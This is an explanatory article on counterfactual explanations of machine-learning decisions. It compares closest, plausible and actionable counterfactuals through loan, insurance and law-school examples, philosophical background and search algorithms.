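# Closest, plausible and actionable counterfactual explanations

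## What a counterfactual explanation is and the kinds in use

A counterfactual explanation states how the input to a model would have had to differ for the model to give a specified different output. Researchers in machine learning developed the idea largely for decisions about individual people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. The models behind these decisions often have internal workings too complicated for anyone to explain, so a counterfactual explanation instead compares one case with one alternative to it.

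Most decisions have many possible counterfactual explanations, and it is not obvious which one to give. The smallest change that would have altered the output may produce a profile of a person who could not exist, and even a realistic alternative may be one that the person who asked cannot achieve. Researchers therefore distinguish closest, plausible and actionable counterfactuals, though they sometimes conflate them.

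### Models, inputs and the decision boundary

A model, here, is a rule that takes in a description of a case and returns an answer. The description consists of features, which for a loan might be income, debts and years in work. One full set of feature values is an input, and the answer is the output. Most work on counterfactual explanations concerns what Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls a classification model, whose output is a class (a category) rather than a number. Usually there are two classes, such as "grant" and "refuse". A person could write such a rule by hand, but in machine learning a computer fits it to past cases, and the result may have millions of interacting parts.

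Every possible input can be pictured as a point on a map. The model outputs "grant" in one region and "refuse" in the rest, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the output switches from one class to the other. The factual input is the one whose output somebody wants explained. A counterfactual explanation identifies a point on the other side of the boundary from the factual input.

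The standard illustration comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a paper on automated decisions and European data protection law. A bank turns down a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 and tells them, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." The general form is that the model gave one output because certain features had certain values, and would have given another if those features had had certain other values and everything else had stayed the same.

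The sentence describes the model and makes no claim about the world. Wachter and colleagues state that such a counterfactual can be true of a judgement that has no basis in reality. Their example is someone who thinks a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. It is true that they would trust the person less without that star sign, even if astrology is baseless. For the same reason, the bank only has to know what its model would have done with an income of £45,000, not how people come to earn that much.

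Wachter and colleagues took the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy, where David Lewis and others had used it to analyse statements about what would have happened. On their account, an ideal counterfactual explanation alters the input as little as possible. But they add that the smallest change may not be the most helpful one, because its relevance also depends on whether the person can change the feature and how probable the change is in real life. The paper that popularised the term "counterfactual explanation" therefore already included the closest, actionable and plausible kinds.

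A case with two features gives more room for disagreement. In an example from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's annual salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. That makes

$75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000,

and the bank refuses. With salary along one side of the map and balance along the other, the decision boundary is a straight line, and the applicant stands $25,000 short of it on the bank's scale. More salary would close the gap, and so would more savings, or some mixture of the two. Which of these to tell the applicant about is the point on which the advocates of the different kinds part company.

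### Valid, close, plausible, actionable

A counterfactual is valid if the model returns the desired output for the changed input. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on that input.

Distance is a function that measures how far two inputs lie apart, and the closest counterfactual is the valid one at the smallest distance from the factual input. Whoever builds the explanation chooses the function, and has to settle questions such as how many dollars of salary weigh as much as a dollar in the bank. (Sparsity, the number of features that change, is a separate matter: a counterfactual can change one feature a great deal or ten features slightly.)

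A counterfactual is plausible if it is valid and resembles real data by some stated test. For this test, *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, measures how probable the changed input is under a statistical model of the data.

A counterfactual is actionable if it is valid and changes only features the person can change, in directions and by amounts that are possible for them. In *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), users specify which features they are willing to change.

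The vocabulary is not settled. Authors also call closeness "proximity", "similarity" or "minimality". The use of "feasible" is even less consistent. Karimi and colleagues use it for what a person can possibly do, and reserve "plausible" for what is believable or realistic. In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) call a counterfactual feasible when a path through existing data points connects it to the factual input. They also note that formal definitions of most of these properties vary widely across the literature.

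A counterfactual can have one of these properties and lack another, as an invented case shows. An insurer's model sorts drivers into a cheap class and an expensive one. A driver goes into the cheap class if she has held a licence for at least eight years, has never had an accident, or drives no more than 6,000 miles a year. One driver is 22, has held her licence for three years, has had one accident and drives 12,000 miles a year, so the model puts her in the expensive class. The distance function adds one point for each year changed in the time she has held her licence, one for each thousand miles changed in her yearly mileage, and ten for each accident changed. Each row below changes only one feature.

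| Change to the driver's record | Distance | Gets the cheap class? | Realistic? | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 miles a year | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Licence held for eight years | 5 | yes | no | no |
| 6,000 miles a year | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| No accident | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| 10 miles a year | about 12 | yes | no | yes |

The closest counterfactual here is the eight-year licence. It is valid, but it is not plausible, because a woman of 22 would have to have passed her driving test at 14. It is not actionable either, because waiting five more years would also make her 27, which is a different change. A record without the accident is plausible, since many drivers of 22 have never had one, but it is not actionable because she cannot undo a crash. Cutting her driving to ten miles a year is valid and actionable, but hardly anyone who insures a car drives so little, and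 the change is twice as large as it needs to be. Driving 11,000 miles is a small, realistic and easy change, but it is not a valid counterfactual because it does not change the outcome.

Most people in her position would presumably want to hear about the 6,000 miles. That option is not the closest partly because the distance function gives mileage an arbitrary weight. If each thousand miles counted as half a point, it would have come first.

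### The same gaps in real data

Wachter and colleagues encountered these gaps in their own experiments. They trained a small neural network on records of American law students to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam score. They then asked what would have to change for a student's predicted result to be average. When they used an ordinary squared distance and restricted race to the two values in the data, the search gave one student a grade average of -1.6 and another 8.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. Both counterfactuals were close and valid, but they described students who could not exist.

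Measuring each change against how much the feature usually varies eliminated the impossible grades. But for two Black students, the closest counterfactual was a higher exam score "and you were 'white'". This is true of the network, but nobody can act on it because it requires a change of race.

A plausible counterfactual can still be impossible for a person to act on. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa to attend a conference. Students from other countries with similar academic records may well get one, so the counterfactual profile is realistic, but the student cannot change their birthplace. The survey also notes the reverse case, in which a person takes only steps open to them but ends up with a profile so unusual that the model cannot classify it with confidence. *P²CE* (2026)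 gives the example of a young person with large investments.

Recent evidence from language models shows that even validity and closeness are hard to achieve together. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make predictions about incomes, house prices and heart disease, then asked each model how the input would have had to differ for it to predict the opposite. The researchers had collected each model's prediction for every possible input, so they knew the closest counterfactual. OpenAI's o3 always gave valid answers, but it changed the input more than necessary, by an average of between 16% and 50% of the data's full range. When the prompt asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models mostly changed the input too little, and average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%.

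A follow-up on text, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. It tested ten open-weight models on film reviews and sentence pairs. With each doubling in model size, the edit flipped the model's own prediction 12 percentage points more often, while staying close to the original. Here, though, "close" means only that much of the text survived, since the smallest edit that would have worked was unknown. Both studies also used models well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

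### Three questions and three aims

Each kind of counterfactual suits a different question. An engineer who wants to know where the decision boundary lies near a particular case needs the closest counterfactual, which shows the smallest change that would change the model's decision. Someone who wants to know what sort of applicant the bank accepts needs a plausible one, which describes a realistic case that would have been approved. An applicant who still wants the loan needs an actionable one, which shows what they can do to get it.

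Even that may not be enough. The survey by Karimi and colleagues separates two questions for the applicant: what profile would have got the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile. The ability to get the desired output by acting is called recourse. Some researchers hold that advice on recourse should recommend actions derived from a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, not just a target profile.

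Wachter and colleagues proposed three aims for explanations, all from the point of view of the person affected by a decision. An explanation should help that person understand why the decision came out as it did, give them grounds to contest it if it went against them, and show them what they could change to get a better result in future, assuming the model stays the same.

The same counterfactual can serve one of these aims well and another badly. The law student who would have had an average prediction with a higher exam score and a different race cannot use this as advice, because nobody can change their race. But it may be the most useful thing the student could learn for a complaint, because it is evidence that the prediction depended on race. A method that excludes every change the person cannot make would miss that evidence. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that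 leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

An applicant can also contest a decision by finding an error in the data behind it. An applicant who learns that the decision depended on an income of £30,000 knows to check that figure, rather than go through what might be tens of thousands of records. If the bank has the income wrong, the applicant can contest the decision whether or not they could ever earn £45,000.

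Wachter and colleagues were most cautious about the third aim, helping people to act. They noted that a pay rise may come from a change of career, which may alter other features in the bank's model and make the counterfactual a poor guide to action. They thought the applicant would still learn from it which facts had influenced the original decision. Karimi and colleagues give the third aim much more weight, treating it as one of the main objectives. They complain that people learn from counterfactual explanations where they need to get to, but not how to get there.

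## The case for the closest counterfactual

The bank in the loan example would accept many profiles, from applicants slightly better off than the one it refused up to millionaires. The simplest rule is to report the profile nearest to the refused applicant. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, treat this as the usual definition of a counterfactual, and add that methods differ in how they formalise closeness. The choice of distance can change the advice completely.

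### The definition and the search

Write x₀ for the factual input, f for the model, y′ for the desired output and d for the distance function. The closest counterfactual is the solution to this problem:

minimise d(x, x₀) over all inputs x for which f(x) = y′.

The closest counterfactual is the input nearest to the applicant's own that gets the desired output. This definition doesn't require the input to resemble real data or to differ only in ways the applicant can change.

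Wachter and colleagues solve a looser version, which suits models such as neural networks that return a number. They combine the two requirements in one quantity and look for the input that makes it smallest:

λ × (f(x) − y′)² + d(x, x₀).

The first term grows with the gap between the model's output and the desired one, and the second grows with the distance. The penalty weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second.

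The search resembles training a model. In training, a computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its behaviour, to reduce its errors on fixed data. Here it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It starts from a random input and makes small adjustments that reduce the combined quantity, repeating until no small adjustment helps. Then it raises λ and searches again, until the output is close enough to y′. Because this search can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, Wachter and colleagues restart it from other random points and keep the best result. Any optimiser that can train the model seems to work.

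The loan example shows why the penalty has to rise. With amounts in thousands of dollars, the applicant scores 200 (a salary of 75 plus five times a balance of 25), and the bank requires 225. The distance here is the change in salary plus the change in balance. With λ at 0.01, the combined quantity is smallest when the balance rises by 3, which leaves the score 10 short. With λ at 0.1, the balance rises by 4.8 and the score is 1 short. With λ at 1, it rises by 4.98 and the score is 0.1 short. In general, the balance rises by 5 − 1/(50λ), which approaches the required 5 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the bank would still refuse the loan.

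This is a general weakness of penalty methods. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) point out in *DASH* that the stopping condition of such methods guarantees neither a changed output nor the shortest distance. The user has to run the model on the result and, if the output hasn't changed, move the input slightly further. The problem is milder for yes-or-no features, because there are only finitely many inputs, so a large enough penalty makes the penalized problem equivalent to the constrained one.

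### How the distance picks the answer

Two distances are especially common. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, as in the calculation above. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The bank counts each thousand in savings five times as much as a thousand in salary, so to get the loan, the applicant's extra salary plus five times the extra balance must come to 25. Raising only the balance would take an increase of 5, compared with 25 for salary. Under unweighted L1, the closest counterfactual raises the balance by 5 and leaves the salary unchanged. Under unweighted L2, it raises the salary by 0.96 and the balance by 4.81.

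The two distances differ in how they count further change to a feature that has already moved. Under L1, the tenth thousand added to a feature counts as much as the first. If changing the balance gives the most score per unit of distance at the start, it still does at the end, so no other feature needs to change. Under L2, a small change to an untouched feature adds almost nothing to the total, while further change to a feature that has already moved adds more and more, so spreading the change across features keeps the distance smaller. Pal and colleagues give the general rule for a model with a locally straight boundary. The shortest L1 step moves only the feature with the strongest effect on the output, and the shortest L2 step moves every feature in proportion to its effect.

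L1 therefore tends to give sparse counterfactuals, which are easier to explain. A second feature may still have to change if the boundary bends or the first feature reaches the end of its permitted range.

Unweighted distances also have an arbitrary element, since they treat a thousand dollars of salary as equal to a thousand in the bank. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

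d(x, x₀) = sum over all features of |change in the feature| ÷ MAD of the feature.

A feature's MAD is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. If five customers have balances of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 90, the median is 3, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 87, and the MAD is 2. The standard deviation of the same balances is about 35, almost entirely because of the customer with 90. Dividing a change by the MAD makes it count for less if people commonly differ by that much, and a few extreme values do not distort the scale.

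Suppose the MAD is 20 for salary and 2 for balance. The salary route now has a distance of 25/20 = 1.25 and the balance route 5/2 = 2.5. The closest counterfactual raises the salary by 25 and leaves the balance unchanged.

| Distance | Added to salary ($000) | Added to balance ($000) |
|---|---|---|
| L1, unweighted | 0 | 5 |
| L2, unweighted | 0.96 | 4.81 |
| Largest single change (L∞) | 4.17 | 4.17 |
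| L1, weighted by MAD | 25 | 0 |

The same refusal by the same model thus gives "save another $5,000" or "earn another $25,000", depending on the distance used. Both counterfactuals are valid, and each is the closest under its own distance. Nothing in the model or the mathematics determines which distance is right. The survey by Karimi and colleagues found that researchers had proposed various distances on intuitive or practical grounds, and it quotes legal scholars who say the law gives no formal guidance either. Wachter and colleagues offer weighted L1 only as a sensible first choice, for others to refine to suit the person and the task.

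### What the law-school experiment showed

The law-school data show how much can depend on this choice. Wachter and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 20 neurons each and, by their count, 941 weights. It was small by modern standards but already hard to explain. A score of 0 represented an average grade, so for each of five students the researchers searched for the smallest change that would bring the prediction to 0.

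The data record white students as 0 and Black students as 1. With an unweighted squared L2 distance, the search treated race as a continuous number and returned meaningless values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. The researchers then ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. This removed the meaningless race values but produced the impossible grade averages, because the distance counted a point of grade average the same as a point of exam score, even though grade averages span about four points and exam scores several dozen. One white student with a poor prediction would have needed a grade average 5.7 points higher and an exam score only 2.3 points higher.

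Under weighted L1, the same student keeps their grade average of 2.7 but needs an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3. None of the five counterfactuals changes the grade average. The other two white students had above-average predictions, and a lower exam score alone would have brought those predictions down to 0. The counterfactuals for the two Black students changed their race to white and raised their exam scores by 5.5 and 7.3 points.

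If the closest counterfactual changes race, the network's output depends on race. If race did not affect the prediction, changing it would only add distance, and a counterfactual without that change would be closer. The profile of some other student with an average prediction would not show this dependence, because that student might differ in ways that the network ignores. Anyone with access to the model can check for the dependence by changing race back and running the model again.

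The experiment covered only five students and one network, and it was meant to demonstrate a method. It does not show how often closest counterfactuals expose a model's use of race.

### Lewis and the closest possible world

Wachter and colleagues derive their definition from the philosophy of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to explanation by saying that a fact helps to explain a model's output if the model would not have given that output had the fact been different. The fact could have been different in many ways, so they use closest possible worlds to decide which way is relevant.

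David Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* (1973) opens with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". On Lewis's view, this concerns situations in which kangaroos have no tails but which otherwise resemble the actual world as much as that permits, so situations in which kangaroos use crutches don't count. His later paper *Ordering Semantics* gives a simple version of the rule, on which a counterfactual is true if its second half holds at every closest world where its first half holds. Robert Stalnaker and John Pollock, who had rival theories, accept the same rule as long as there are only finitely many worlds.

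Counterfactual explanation uses this idea in reverse. Lewis supposes a change in the facts and works out what would follow, while someone explaining a model starts with the desired outcome, such as a granted loan, and looks for the nearest facts that would produce it. The statement "with $30,000 in the bank you would have got the loan" is true even if a smaller change would also have worked. Calling that balance the closest counterfactual adds the claim that no smaller change would have been enough.

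Wachter and colleagues do not adopt Lewis's account of what makes worlds similar, and they note that philosophers have long debated such measures without agreeing. Lewis compares whole worlds, including their histories and laws of nature, while a distance function compares two short lists of features.

Lewis also denied that there must be a single closest world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* distinguishes "uniqueness", the assumption that there is at most one closest world, from the "limit assumption", which is roughly that worlds cannot keep getting closer for ever. Stalnaker's theory relies on both assumptions, and Lewis rejected both.

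Lewis argued against uniqueness by asking what would have been true if the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. A world where both are French seems no closer to ours than one where both are Italian. He argued against the limit assumption by supposing that a printed line slightly shorter than an inch had been longer than an inch. A world where the line measures 1.01 inches is closer to ours than one where it measures 1.1, and one where it measures 1.001 is closer still. The series continues without end, so no world is the closest.

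Lewis therefore used a more general rule that works even if no world is closest. Under this rule, a counterfactual is true if some world where both halves hold is closer than any world where only the first half holds. Kaufmann (2017), in *The Limit Assumption*, observes that writers routinely make the assumption anyway because it lets them use the simpler definition.

### Ties and missing minima in models

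Models have both of these features. If the MAD for balance in the loan example were 4 instead of 2, the balance route would have a distance of 5/4 = 1.25, the same as the salary route. Every mixture of the two that just reaches the required score would also have this distance, so there would be infinitely many closest counterfactuals. Ties are even more common if distance is the number of features changed. Raising the balance by 5 then ties with raising the salary by 25 or by 250.

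The survey by Karimi and colleagues notes that there may be one closest counterfactual, several, or none if no input gets the desired output. It also warns that an organisation with several to choose from can pick the most socially acceptable one. One remedy is to report all of them. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) extends an exact solver to list every smallest set of features whose change alters the output of a common type of model, along with the values that alter it. A complete list prevents the organisation from reporting only the tied counterfactuals it prefers, though it still chooses how to measure distance.

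A closest counterfactual may not exist when a threshold is strict. The bank grants a loan if the score reaches 225, so adding exactly 5 to the balance is enough. If the score had to exceed 225, then 5.01 would work, 5.001 would work and be closer, and there would be no smallest sufficient change. This hardly matters for money, since nobody can save less than a cent, but many models treat features as continuous and have strict thresholds. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, deal with strictness in the output by requiring the desired class to win by a small fixed margin. The solver then finds the closest input that meets this margin, which someone has to choose.

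### Finding a closest counterfactual and proving it

The penalty method can return a good counterfactual, but it cannot show that nothing closer exists. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) describes a system called MACE that can show this to within a tolerance set in advance. It translates the model and the distance into logical formulae and passes them to a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.

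MACE then narrows down the smallest distance by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. In the loan example under unweighted L1, suppose that this distance lies between 0 and 16. The solver finds a valid counterfactual within a distance of 8, proves that there is none within 4, finds one within 6 and within 5, and proves that there is none within 4.5. The smallest distance must therefore lie between 4.5 and 5. If all distances run from 0 to 1, ten steps bring the result to within a thousandth of the true minimum and 17 steps to within a hundred-thousandth. The proofs also establish a distance below which no counterfactual exists.

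The researchers tested MACE on 500 people from each of three datasets, which covered census incomes, credit card defaults and reoffending. It reduced the distance to the counterfactual by an average of 70%, 75% and 21% respectively, compared with the other methods they tried. Part of that gain arose because one of those methods could only choose among people already in the data. MACE was slow on large models, and the neural networks in these tests had only two hidden layers of ten neurons.

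Exact methods have improved greatly since then for tree ensembles, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is a flowchart of questions such as "is the balance above 20?". These thresholds divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and the model's output is constant within each one, so a solver only has to compare regions. Khouna and colleagues ran four exact methods on ten datasets. For one common type of ensemble with 100 trees, their own method found and certified the closest counterfactual in a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, depending on the dataset. MACE was best in only one of 3,380 comparisons. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) do the slow part once for each model, by reducing the ensemble to a set of labelled boxes. Finding the nearest box with the desired label then takes milliseconds.

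Neural networks remain harder. Pal and colleagues gave exact solvers one minute per query on networks with two, four or eight layers, and the solvers certified an answer in just under two-thirds of cases. The researchers' own search method cannot certify its answers, but it came within 1% of the optimum in 83% of the certified cases. Under L1 and L2, Wachter and colleagues' 2017 method ranked second among the approximate methods in how often it came within 5% of the best distance any of them found.

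In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collect results showing that the closest counterfactual is easy to compute for linear models and single decision trees, but hard for neural networks and most ensembles. They also prove that, for yes-or-no inputs, no fast method can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best value of Wachter and colleagues' combined quantity, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. They suggest that researchers should often accept a reasonably good counterfactual instead of insisting on the closest one.

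That advice seems too pessimistic for tree ensembles. The proofs concern worst-case models, and Khouna and colleagues solved nearly every case they tried on realistic ones. Rough answers can also mislead. People tend to read a counterfactual as the least they would have had to change, so a distant one overstates the effort required, and Khouna and colleagues report that approximate methods regularly return counterfactuals more than ten times as far away as the closest one. These errors can also vary between applicants, so that one gets an accurate answer and another a needlessly demanding one. For large neural networks, however, a good approximation is usually the best available.

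### What recommends the closest counterfactual

The main attraction of the closest counterfactual is that computing it requires only the model, the factual input and a distance function. It doesn't require a statistical model of the population or a causal model of how salaries and savings affect each other. Even the weighted distance needs only one number per feature from the data.

Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals don't need a causal model when they are used to find errors in a person's records. A clerk who mistypes a balance does not change the salary, so it is right to treat the features as independent for this purpose. They also give a statistical reason for using L1 distance. If recording errors follow a Laplace distribution, the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. The probability of several independent errors then falls exponentially with the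 sum of their sizes, each divided by its typical scale. That sum is a weighted L1 distance, so the closest counterfactual describes the most likely set of errors that could have led the lender to refuse the loan.

The argument is good, but it supports a slightly different distance from the one they use. Each feature should be scaled by how wrong its records tend to be, whereas the MAD measures how much people differ. Recorded salaries, for example, may vary widely between applicants and still be accurate to the dollar.

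A closest counterfactual also reveals only one point near the boundary and nothing about the model's internal workings, which suits companies that want to protect trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming their models. The explanation is still exactly true of the model at that point. Wachter and colleagues contrast it with the common practice of explaining a complex model by a simpler one that imitates it near a given case. The simpler model can be badly wrong for other inputs and is hard for lay people to interpret.

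The closest counterfactual does reveal more than one point, though. Karimi and colleagues observe in their survey that every input nearer than the closest counterfactual must get the same output as the factual input. Under unweighted L1, the loan applicant's closest counterfactual is 5 away, so a friend with a salary of 77 and a balance of 27, who is only 4 away, must also have been refused. The applicant has learned something about the friend that the bank never meant to disclose. With enough such explanations, an outsider could reconstruct the model.

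That guarantee is the best reason for anyone investigating a model to ask for the closest counterfactual, which shows where the boundary lies near a particular case, even when the result is embarrassing. The same search on images yields adversarial examples. Karimi and colleagues used MACE on a model that predicted income from census records and found that many people's closest counterfactuals changed their age, and that a substantial share made them younger. Under L1, 20% of the 500 people had a counterfactual of this kind. When the researchers didn't allow age to change for those people, the distance to the closest remaining counterfactual doubled on average. They took this as a sign that the model relied heavily on age, which could be unfair and in some settings unlawful.

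For the same model, the share of counterfactuals that changed age was 13% when distance was the number of features changed, and 84% when it was the largest single change. The share therefore does not measure how much the model uses age. An auditor who finds a counterfactual that changes age can conclude that age matters to the output, but needs other evidence to say how much.

### The authors' own reservations

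Wachter and colleagues warned that the smallest change may not help the person most, and they did not recommend giving people only the closest counterfactual. They thought that several different counterfactuals would often be more informative, and that the choice among them should reflect what the person is capable of and what ethics or the law requires the organisation to disclose. A single counterfactual may point to a correct fact that the person cannot change, even if they could have changed another fact that would also have altered the decision. Their method restarts the search from random points, which can produce different solutions to offer as alternatives.

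They also had doubts about realism, writing of images that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close. Later results on ordinary tabular data support these doubts. Khouna and colleagues checked their closest counterfactuals with an outlier detector set to flag 10% of the real training examples. On the census data 96% of the counterfactuals passed, but on a dataset of wheat seeds only 18% did.

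A defender of closeness can try to meet these objections by having the distance function give more weight to changes that are difficult or unusual. Weighting by MAD is a modest step towards this, since it counts a change as smaller if people often differ by that amount. But differences between people are a poor guide to what one person can do. In the loan example, salaries vary more between customers than balances do, so the weighted distance favours a pay rise of a third over $5,000 of extra savings, even though the applicant may well find the savings easier.

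## The case for plausible counterfactuals

A weighted distance can make some changes count more than others, but it treats each feature separately. A salary of $75,000 and a balance of $30,000 may each be common among the bank's customers, even if hardly any customer has both. Advocates of plausible counterfactuals still search for the nearest valid input, but only among inputs that resemble real data.

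### What can go wrong at the nearest point

*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) criticises the closest counterfactual because it may lie where there are few or no data points. If nobody resembles the counterfactual, there is no precedent to suggest that a person could reach it. In the paper's hypothetical example, an insurer advises a life insurance applicant with a severe disability to do more sport.

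They also argue against trusting the model in such places. A model learns from past cases, so its outputs tend to be less reliable where those cases are sparse, especially near the decision boundary, where the closest counterfactual usually lies. An applicant who reaches such a profile gets the loan because of a prediction based on little data. Poyiadzi and colleagues infer a high risk of default. That goes a little too far, since sparse data make the risk uncertain rather than high, but the uncertainty would still be unwelcome to both the bank and the applicant.

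Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) warn in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* that an explanation may rely on an artefact of the model. A classifier has to return a class for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Among such inputs, the position of the boundary may be an accident of how the model fitted the data. An explanation that relies on it can be true of the model but have no connection to anything the model learned from real cases. Laugel and colleagues suggest that a doctor would find such an explanation of a diagnosis useless, if not dangerous.

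How often this happens depends on the data, as Khouna and colleagues showed with outlier checks on census records and wheat seeds. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) separates two quantities that help explain such differences: how far a case is from the boundary, and how well the data support the desired class on the other side. A case can be very near the boundary and still have almost no data beyond it.

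### The loan example with a plausibility limit

Let P be the plausible set, which contains every input that passes some chosen test of realism. The problem becomes:

minimise d(x, x₀) over all inputs x in P for which f(x) = y′.

Requiring plausibility can only remove candidates, so the closest plausible counterfactual is never nearer to the original input than the closest counterfactual. If the closest counterfactual is plausible, the two are the same.

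Suppose the balances of the bank's customers scatter around 0.3 times their salaries, with a standard deviation of 2.5 (all amounts in thousands of dollars). A profile counts as plausible if its balance is within two standard deviations, or 5, of the usual balance for its salary. The usual balance for the applicant's salary of 75 is 22.5, so the applicant's balance of 25 is one standard deviation above it. Under unweighted L1, the closest counterfactual keeps the salary at 75 and raises the balance to 30. That is 7.5, or three standard deviations, above the usual balance, so the counterfactual is implausible.

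To get the loan, the applicant's salary plus five times the balance must reach 225. To remain plausible, the balance must not exceed 0.3 times the salary plus 5. A dollar of savings adds more to the score than a dollar of salary, so the shortest route uses as much extra balance as the limit allows. Both conditions then hold exactly:

salary + 5 × (0.3 × salary + 5) = 225.

The solution is a salary of 80 and a balance of 29. The applicant would need $5,000 more in salary and $4,000 more in savings, a distance of 9 instead of 5.

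A different limit gives a different answer:

| Largest deviation allowed (standard deviations) | Salary ($000) | Balance ($000) | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 29 | 9 |
| 1 | 85 | 28 | 13 |
| 0 | 90 | 27 | 17 |

Tightening the plausibility threshold by one standard deviation adds 4 to the distance. The data show how much balances vary, but someone still has to decide how unusual a balance can be before it counts as implausible.

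The limit also reduces sparsity. The closest counterfactual changes only the balance, but the closest plausible one changes both features. With a limit of two standard deviations, no change to the balance alone is both valid and plausible. Changing the salary alone works only if it rises to exactly 100, which is 25 away.

The bank would still lend to someone with a salary of 75 and a balance of 30, because the plausibility limit does not change the model. The limit excludes this fact from the possible explanations, which may hide something about how the model behaves.

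### Ways to define the plausible set

The simplest test keeps each feature within the range of values found in the data. It would have removed the impossible grade averages from Wachter and colleagues' law-school experiment, but not the salary of 75 with a balance of 30, because plenty of better-paid customers have that much saved. A stricter test accepts only points inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point. Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, object that the hull can still include outliers in areas with hardly any data.

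Density deals with combinations directly. A density function measures how thickly the data lie around each possible input. *CounterFlow* (2026) adopts a definition that André Artelt and Barbara Hammer proposed in 2020, in which a plausible counterfactual must have a density above a fixed threshold ε among inputs of the desired class:

p(x | y′) > ε.

The restriction to the desired class matters because refused applicants alone can make an area dense. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) gives this reason for using the same kind of density. It also warns that a high threshold can require a larger change or make every counterfactual unreachable. The true density is unknown and has to be estimated. Kernel density estimation, a standard method, places a small hump on every data point and adds them together. According to Sabu and colleagues,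 it scales poorly to many features and handles categories such as occupation badly.

Many researchers use generative models instead, which learn to produce new cases that resemble the data. A variational autoencoder, for example, learns to compress each case into a short code and to rebuild realistic cases from such codes. REVISE (Joshi and colleagues, 2019) and C-CHVAE (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2020) use these codes to find counterfactuals, so every counterfactual they return is the output of a network trained to produce realistic cases. This encourages plausibility but doesn't guarantee it. Sabu and colleagues note that C-CHVAE doesn't compute exact probabilities and checks for outliers only after generating a counterfactual.

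An autoencoder can also serve as a test of plausibility. It reconstructs familiar inputs accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an input is unlike the training data. *Fair Recourse for All* measures plausibility this way.

PAR, the method of Sabu and colleagues, uses a type of model that gives exact probabilities to search for the most probable profile among accepted cases, subject to limits on which features may change and roughly how many. This objective is more demanding than a threshold, which selects the nearest profile that is probable enough.

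Another way to ensure realism is to start from a real case, as *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) does. It finds the training case nearest to the factual input among those the model correctly assigns to the other class. The simplest version returns this neighbour unchanged. The other three copy the neighbour's values into the factual input one feature at a time and stop as soon as the predicted class changes. At each step, one version chooses the feature that shifts the model's score most, another the feature with the largest shift per unit of distance, and the third the feature with the largest shift multiplied by the fall in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. All four versions always find a counterfactual, because copying every feature would produce the neighbour itself.

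In one example, a model predicts that a 52-year-old woman who works 60 hours a week earns less than $50,000. The counterfactuals optimised for sparsity and for closeness both add $5,178 in capital gains and change nothing else. The one optimised for plausibility also makes her 54, probably because people with higher capital gains tend to be older in these data. The neighbour taken from the real data is 54, has the same capital gains and works only 50 hours. The capital gains alone are enough to change the prediction, and the extra years and shorter hours make the profile more typical.

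All these methods take the model as given. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead changes how the model learns so that it yields more plausible counterfactuals.

### Justified counterfactuals

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. The idea is that the model then puts both in that class for similar reasons. The counterfactual doesn't have to lie in a dense area. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a separate region that the model assigns to the desired class but that contains no correctly classified training case.

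Nobody can check a complex model's output at every point on a continuous path, so a chain of points replaces the path. Each point must be within a small distance ε of the next, and the model must give them all the same output.

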